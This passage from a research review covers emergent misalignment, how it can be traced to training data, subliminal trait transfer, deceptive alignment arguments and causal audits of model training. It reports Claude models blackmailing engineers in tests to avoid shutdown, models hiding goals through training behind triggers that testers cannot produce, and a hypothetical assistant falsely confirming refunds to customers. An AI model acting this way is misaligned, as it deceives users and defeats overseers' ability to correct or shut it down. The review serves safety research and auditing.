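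Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages the mechanism a model uses to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so fine-tuning in general caused much of the increase. If they are right, part of what looks like a new set of goals is a loss of consistency, which could arise without any training example teaching it.

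### Tracing the behaviour to training documents

Attribution works reasonably well when the candidate causes are fine-tuning examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranked such examples by their estimated effect on misalignment and checked the ranking by retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used approximate influence functions to select data that made retrained models more or less misaligned. This worked better than selecting examples by how wrong and assertive they were. However, the most influential examples differed between models, and the scores did not show why they were influential.

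It is much harder to trace the behaviour back to pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four models with 7 to 27 billion weights:

1. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and, separately, on good advice from the same field.
2. They compared the two versions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text.
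3. They selected features that had become more active in the harmful version and seemed related to misalignment, then amplified each one in a well-behaved model.
4. They ranked one million web pages by how strongly each page activated the features that had caused misalignment.

About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment when amplified, while random features almost never did. Amplifying the strongest selected feature, which responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored", made 62% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

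The pages that most activated the features included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 pages for each of 23 features, and in 21 cases the matching feature became more active.

They then tested whether such pages could cause misalignment. For three features, they turned 1,000 highly ranked pages into question-answer pairs by writing a question to match each page and tidying the page's text into an answer without changing its meaning. In another version, a language model used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also made synthetic pairs from randomly chosen pages. The table gives the results for two models at the same learning rate.

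| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages with questions added | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs inspired by those pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs inspired by random pages | 3.8% | – | 4.0% | – |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the synthetic versions of the pages reliably induce emergent misalignment but the human-written pages do not. The synthetic pairs also induced misalignment when the pages came from the other model's feature.

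Part of the difference between the synthetic pairs and the human-written web pages arises because training on the web pages damaged the models' ability to answer questions coherently, and an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers alone, Gemma 2's misalignment rate was 8.6% after training on the web pages and 7.5% after training on the synthetic pairs. For Gemma 3, the rates were 6.7% and 11.5%.

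#### Why the documents might have failed

One explanation is that the attribution was wrong. The method finds pages that resemble what a feature responds to, and a page can do this without having taught the model anything. The models' developers have not released their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection as a stand-in and do not know whether any of the models saw these pages. Even so, across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with synthetic pairs from the selected pages than with pairs from random ones.

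The evidence that format matters is more direct. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues produced broad misalignment using human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. That conflicts with the idea that only machine-written text has this effect, and suggests that the question-and-answer form matters more. But even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, so these models may partly have been losing their earlier safety training.

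The pages could also have mattered only at an earlier stage. Text about villains might help a model form the concept of a villain early in pretraining, after which the model learns nothing new from more such text. Fine-tuning would then lead the model to associate the existing concept with the assistant, and a short synthetic dialogue might do this better than a web page. Vetter and colleagues suggest much the same interpretation.

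Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They looked for directions in a model's internal activity that make it act evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. In OLMo-3, a seven-billion-weight model with public checkpoints, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions still changed the finished assistant's behaviour, although their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

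Training a model further on a page shows how sensitive the trained model is to that page, but finding out whether the page helped form the concept requires retraining the model or replaying its training. Vetter and colleagues' test could therefore miss a page that formed the concept, or pick out one that the model never saw. Removing such pages from pretraining and checking whether the features still formed would settle the question, but this was beyond their computing budget. For now, format is the best-supported explanation, though it doesn't rule out that the documents played a role earlier in training.

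### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything related to that behaviour. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, the student also came to prefer owls. They called this subliminal learning. It worked when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent.

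A simplified calculation shows why shared weights help. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that produces the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, calculated on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J · d. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

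η · Jᵀ · J · d

The part of this movement that points along d is proportional to

dᵀ · Jᵀ · J · d = ‖J · d‖²

This can never be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, including the changes that produce the trait. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because both J and the difference between its weights and the teacher's have changed.

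*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dependence in terms of the models' internal activity. In this account, the instruction to love an animal adds a nearly constant vector to the teacher's activity, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. The student can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also produces the preference. In another model, imitating the same numbers does not lead to the same vector.

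Later work shows that shared starting weights help but are not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed animal preferences between small Pythia models with different pretraining histories. They counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
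|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even a different data order during pretraining reduced the typical gain by about five-sixths. In a second family of models, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the pretraining text. When students learned from the teacher's full list of word probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage, but that list includes probabilities for the animal names themselves.

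The effect can also be fragile, and its strength varies with the set-up. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened when the test used a different system prompt from the training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training all the weights, so it does not require low-rank adaptation.

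#### What this means for attribution scores

Training on the same list of numbers can make one model prefer owls and leave another nearly unchanged, so the effect depends on the model as well as the list's content. A filter for harmful text would not flag the list, and neither would a search like Vetter and colleagues' if the numbers did not activate the relevant feature. Scoring examples by their meaning cannot identify this kind of cause.

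Gradient-based scores have an advantage here because they use the weights of the model that learned from the example. They could in principle give the numbers a high score in one model and a low score in another. But a score calculated on a substitute model, or on a later checkpoint, may not apply to the model that learned from the data. Tang and colleagues found that susceptibility changed even within one pretraining run. Students from early checkpoints acquired little from the numbers, but the effect rose sharply later in pretraining.

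The numbers did contain a measurable signal, however, although what a model learned from it depended on the model. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models.

### Alignment training that carried over and training that did not

Researchers can also study where a bad behaviour comes from by testing which training removes it, as Anthropic has done with its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, models from the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this.

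Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to those used to test it, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

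A different dataset generalised much better. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the assistant never has to choose between its own goals and principles. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling those tests, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

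In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on rewards for its behaviour. In the ordering experiments, too, later training did not erase the effect of an earlier phase.

These results show why the choice of behaviour to attribute matters. Training on near-copies of a test can greatly improve the test score, so an accurate attribution score for that test should show those examples as highly beneficial, even though they do little elsewhere. To detect this, an auditor would need to calculate attribution scores for several kinds of unfamiliar situation.

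Kutasov and colleagues believe the blackmail arose because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of chat, leaving the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining when it acted on its own. They suspect that many of those expectations came from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, which fits this explanation.

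But, as with the relabelled examples in the retraining tests, we cannot infer the cause of a behaviour from what reduces it. Stories about good AI systems could reduce blackmail even if stories about bad ones had never contributed to it. Repeating the pretraining without the science fiction would test the explanation directly.

### What a fixed starting model leaves out

Most of these experiments start from a finished pretrained model, often one of the same few Qwen models, so any effects of pretraining's initial weights and data order are the same in every run. The experiments can show that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model, but not whether another pretraining run on the same data would have produced it. They provide even less evidence about whether a model could acquire a lasting goal during pretraining.

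The few studies that change pretraining give mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data. Some were much less misaligned than others at first, but all four became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. No pretraining condition consistently gave better protection.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial tasks and varied how much of the pretraining data showed the misaligned way of doing each task. This had little effect on how broadly misalignment later spread for an easy task, but it mattered for a harder one, apparently because the model needed the earlier examples to build the representations that let misalignment spread.

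Both studies changed the pretraining data, so neither isolates path dependence. Isolating it would require several pretraining runs on the same data with different seeds, each followed by the same harmful fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues used this design with ordinary safety training, and researchers could also use it to test whether emergent misalignment depends on the pretraining run.

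## What an audit can establish about how a model acquired its goals

An auditor who finds that a model misleads its users needs to establish both what goals the model has now and how training gave it those goals. Apart from randomness in sampling, the finished weights determine how the model responds to any input, so in principle the auditor can study its present goals without knowing its history. Nadaf, for example, removed a misaligned persona without knowing which pretraining documents had created it.

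How a model became deceptive matters when a developer wants to prevent a recurrence. If a batch of data caused the deception, the next model trained on that batch will probably deceive users too. If an unlucky seed caused it, the developer could keep the data and train again. Responsibility also depends on this history, since a contractor who supplied the data can reasonably ask whether the model would have turned out the same without it.

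Developers also need a model's training history to judge whether a repair worked. Further training may suppress a behaviour in the cases they test but leave it in others, as when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on near-copies of a test. More varied tests can reveal that the behaviour remains, but only new training runs can show whether the corrected training process still produces it.

### The argument that training favours deception

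History would matter even more if a model could acquire a goal early in training and then hide it. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training produces such models by default. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training so that it can survive training and pursue a different goal later. Ordinary dishonesty doesn't require such a plan; for example, a language model may reproduce a common programming error even though it could write the correct code.

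During training, a deceptively aligned model behaves just like a model that has the intended goal. Which one emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are so demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

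- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal and does what its developers want only to get through training.

#### With high path dependence

If the path matters, the likeliest outcome is the one that training can reach in few steps, each of which improves performance. Hubinger traces the paths as follows:

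1. The model starts with proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, it may learn to go right instead of learning to seek the coin.
2. Training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together. Internal alignment would require perfect proxies before the model learns how its own training works, which is unlikely if the goal is complex.
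3. Once the model understands its training, its knowledge describes the intended goal better than its proxies do. Using that knowledge would improve its performance.
4. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to this knowledge, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer is hard to get exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother that sometimes fails.
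5. Training could instead extend the proxies into the long term. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to perform well now, so it uses everything it knows about its training at once.
6. Performance then no longer depends on what the proxies are, so training stops correcting them.

Hubinger considers the change in step 5 much simpler than the one in step 4, and so expects deception.

#### With low path dependence

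If training reaches the same solution whatever path it takes, only the properties of that solution matter. Hubinger considers two, simplicity and speed. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models all need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs an accurate pointer to it. Simplicity favours deceptive models because they can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one.

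A preference for less computation favours the other two, because a deceptive model has to use computation to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that developers could exploit this. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that fitted the training data generalised worst, which suggests that a strong preference for less computation would make models less useful.

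Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected deception either way. In the comments, Hubinger estimated a roughly 90% chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and roughly 70% for language modelling, but asked readers not to take the figures too seriously.

#### What each case implies for early intervention

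If training is highly path-dependent, developers should act early, because partway through training a model may have flawed proxy goals that they can inspect and correct before it has a reason to hide them. Hubinger warns that training a model out of deception after it has appeared may only make it more careful about when to deceive.

When path dependence is low, a late reorganisation of the model can undo an early correction and invalidate an early check, so developers would have to change what training favours overall. But *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* notes that laboratories with slightly different recipes could expect similar results under low path dependence, whereas high path dependence might require them to copy a safe recipe very closely. The paper also says that an early correction could be a shallow patch that later training erases, even where early checks are accurate.

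### Replies to the argument

Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's post, questions the gap in step 3. He argues that a model probably develops a detailed understanding of the intended goal because it uses that understanding to choose its actions, in which case its proxies would improve as its understanding does. Kirk also disputes the simplicity argument. A deceptive model needs to understand the intended goal to imitate it, so an aligned model could point to that same understanding with little added complexity. Hubinger argues that corrigible models are unlikely because that pointer is hard to specify, so this objection applies to both halves of the argument.

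David Johnston argues that if each step reduces the loss on all the training data, as the high-path-dependence argument seems to assume, the order of the data makes no difference. The high-path-dependence argument then describes one typical path and gives no reason to expect different seeds to end with different goals. It would be about the general direction of training, and could hold even if path dependence in the narrow sense were low. Another commenter, ojorgensen, asks why the same steps would not also occur with low path dependence. An anonymous reply suggests that they might, but that training could still move on to a different solution afterwards.

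In the discussion of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one participant suggests that loss depends little on the training path, while particular representations and behaviours depend on it moderately or strongly. The seed studies support this for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. So an auditor cannot infer that two training runs produced models with the same goals from the fact that they reached the same loss.

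An outcome that is rare across random seeds may still be easy to produce on purpose. Another participant gave the example of an outcome that only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to. Picking out that start takes about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, but a simple intervention may supply them. In a small demonstration network, penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps produced a different decision boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The opponent in this exchange accepted that such nudges probably work but would not call the result path dependence, because normal training would almost never produce it. The opponent is right under the narrow definition, since the penalty changes the training recipe, but an auditor who suspects tampering should still worry about such interventions.

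A commenter asked Hubinger why developers could not simply test a finished model on inputs unlike its training data. Hubinger replied that a model might misbehave only on inputs that testers cannot produce. For example, the trigger could be the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but too hard for anyone to calculate today. Hubinger expects that tests offering a fake opportunity to misbehave would catch some early deceptive models but would work less well as models improved.

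The argument depends on judgements about which changes are easy for training to make, and the experiments on path dependence have not tested those judgements in models with long-term goals. The argument gives auditors a reason to look at the middle of training, but it is not evidence that any particular model is deceptive.

### What an auditor may claim at each level of access

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which support different claims about a model's history. Outside auditors usually start with the access described in the top row of the table.

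| Access, in addition to the training data | Strongest claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | The model is now sensitive to this data | Further training with and without the data, over several data orders |
| Checkpoints and data order | The behaviour appeared between these steps, and this data affected it during that window | Behaviour tests on each checkpoint, and short continuations with data removed |
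| Ability to retrain | This data makes the behaviour more likely under this recipe | Full runs with and without the data, over several seeds, with an equal amount of other data removed as a control |

An auditor who has only checkpoints can determine when a behaviour appeared and calculate trajectory scores. To validate those scores, the auditor also needs permission to run short stretches of training, as Lee and colleagues did in their arithmetic windows.

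Many outsiders have less access than the top row describes, because they can only send a model questions. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested whether an auditor could calculate attribution scores on a substitute model trained on the same data. This worked reasonably well when the substitute was from the same architecture family as the target, even if its size differed. It failed when the substitute's architecture was chosen at random, even if the substitute had learned to imitate the target's answers.

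Zhang, Deng and colleagues also found that scores from untrained networks carried some useful information. An untrained network has no training history, so these scores must reflect general relationships between the data and the architecture. They point out that the linear datamodeling score cannot measure how well a method explains one particular checkpoint. A substitute network can therefore help an auditor choose which data to investigate, but it cannot show what happened in the target's own training run.

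### A hypothetical audit

A hypothetical assistant handles refunds. In 30% of test conversations where the payment system returns an error, it tells the customer that the refund has gone through. It reports errors honestly in every other setting. The auditor suspects that it learned to give these false confirmations from a contractor's 2,000 transcripts, in which human agents reassured customers before checking the payment. The results below are invented, and the numbers of runs are rough estimates because there is no established standard for such an audit.

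#### With the final model

The auditor first checks whether the assistant has misread the error message. If the assistant correctly records the failed payment in a note to the company but tells the customer that the refund succeeded, it probably did not misread the message. This would establish deception in one setting, but not a hidden long-term goal.

To measure sensitivity, the auditor trains the finished model a little further on three versions of the data: all of it, all except the contractor's transcripts, and all except 2,000 random support conversations. With ten data orders for each, this takes about 30 short runs. Suppose the rate of false confirmations ends at 22% without the transcripts and at 30% in the other two conditions. The auditor can then say that the present model is sensitive to the transcripts, but not that it learned to deceive from them. Even if leaving them out made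 no difference, they could still be the source of the deception, because the model might already have learned all it could from them.

#### With checkpoints and the data order

Next, the auditor tests the saved checkpoints and finds that the rate of false confirmations was 1% until step 400 of fine-tuning and had reached 25% by step 600. The auditor then reruns steps 400 to 600 from the step 400 checkpoint, five times unchanged, five times without the transcripts and five times without an equal number of random conversations. The unchanged runs show how much the result varies through rounding alone.

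These 15 short runs test one suspected cause. To search for others, the auditor could calculate trajectory scores and validate them with about 50 more runs, each leaving out a random subset of the data. Lee and colleagues used 48 such runs.

If the rate reaches about 25% with the transcripts but only 5% without them, the transcripts caused most of the rise within that window. Later data might still have taught the same habit, so the auditor should continue some of the runs to the end of fine-tuning. These runs cannot show what pretraining contributed.

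#### With the ability to retrain

Finally, the auditor repeats all of fine-tuning with ten seeds in each of the three conditions, making 30 full runs. Suppose eight of ten models deceive customers after training on all the data, eight of ten after training without a random set of conversations, and one of ten after training without the transcripts. If the transcripts had no effect, a difference as large as eight against one would arise about once in 180 such comparisons.

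Three seeds per condition might not be enough, because even a perfect split of three against none would arise by chance one time in ten.

The auditor can now say that, starting from this pretrained model, the transcripts make deception much more likely. One model trained without them was still deceptive, so removing them does not eliminate the risk. With only ten runs, the remaining risk could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

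To find out whether the result depends on the pretrained model, the auditor would need perhaps five new pretraining runs, each fine-tuned twice with the transcripts and twice without. Chang and colleagues cite 15,000 GPU-hours for pretraining a model with seven billion weights, so five runs would take 75,000 GPU-hours before any fine-tuning. The largest models would take far more. An auditor could use a smaller model instead, but the conclusion would then apply only to that model.

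A dispute with the contractor may be about this particular assistant rather than the average run. To settle it, the auditor would replay the original fine-tuning, changing only which data is left out: the transcripts in one replay, and a different random group of conversations in each of several others. If the assistant became honest only when the transcripts were missing, they made the difference in this run. If it also became honest in many of the other replays, the run was so unstable that almost any change could have altered the outcome, and the contractor would have a good defence.

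#### The records a developer must keep

None of this is possible unless the developer saved the right information during training:

- Checkpoints must include the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, and they should be frequent enough to narrow down when a behaviour appeared.
- The data must be kept in its final form, with the contents and order of every batch and the source of each document.
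- The developer needs the random seeds, the step-size schedule, the exact version of the code, and the hardware and software settings that affect rounding.
- A log should record every restart, change of data and manual adjustment during the run.
- For reinforcement learning, the developer also needs the tasks, the model's responses and the rewards.

For a model with 100 billion weights, a checkpoint takes about 1.2 terabytes if it stores each weight and the AdamW optimiser's two running averages for that weight as 32-bit numbers. A hundred checkpoints therefore take about 120 terabytes, which is a manageable amount of storage.

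Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because a model trained without the transcripts would respond differently. The replay has to generate new responses instead of reusing the recorded ones.

### Whether attribution is more useful for future training

An audit examines past training, but data attribution may be more valuable for deciding what to train on next. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* for using attribution to discover properties of data that developers can turn into general selection rules. Developers can test such a property on new data and other models, unlike a ranking of documents, which applies only to the run that produced it.

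The training examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to add next, because data that did little earlier may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd isolated words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these and penalised only about 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models with up to a billion weights.

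The selected tokens worked for larger models trained on the same text. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether the rule would work on new text, or whether it would beat a lightweight toxicity classifier once the resources used to discover the rule are counted. They report no new experiments, and they say their position fails if rules derived from attribution cannot outperform less resource-intensive selection methods given the same total resources.

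Their proposal fits Lee and colleagues' finding that families of examples had similar influence across seeds while individual examples did not. An auditor could use it to prevent a recurrence without a complete account of one model's past. In the refund case, a useful finding might be that conversations in which someone confirms an action before checking it encourage deception, regardless of who supplied them. But Matlin and colleagues stress that a successful change to the data does not prove the explanation that motivated it. For example, removing the transcripts could help because they were unusually short rather than because they contained premature reassurance.

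They also caution against using unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, as a substitute for retraining. Suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, so an auditor who erased the transcripts' apparent effect still wouldn't know how a model trained without them would behave.

### What outside assessors could see by late 2026

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models shortly before release. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint, to a version described as "railfree" and to the model's raw chain of thought. Such an API lets an assessor test behaviour but does not supply the gradients that attribution scores require.

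In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had already received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Comparing these could show roughly when a behaviour appeared, but not which data produced it.

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of the final checkpoint miss problems that arise earlier in development. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let embedded evaluators help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models.

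Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for InternetUA that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

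Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, citing its social ties to AI companies, its small staff and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. The auditor's independence matters in a causal audit because the developer supplies the records and can influence which runs the auditor can repeat.

In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and an agreed scope for each assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations after post-training. The review mainly concerns how well OpenAI can detect present behaviour.

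Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closer to addressing how models acquire their goals. It describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. One of the team's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. An answer could identify a dangerous pressure in training even without tracing any particular model's behaviour to its training data.

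OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors.

It is unclear whether either company's arrangements give assessors access to saved training checkpoints, data order and training logs, or allow them to rerun parts of training. Employee-like access could include all of these, but an employee who assesses risk may not have permission to use them, or the computing power for dozens of runs. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so its reports could show how much of the training record it was able to examine.
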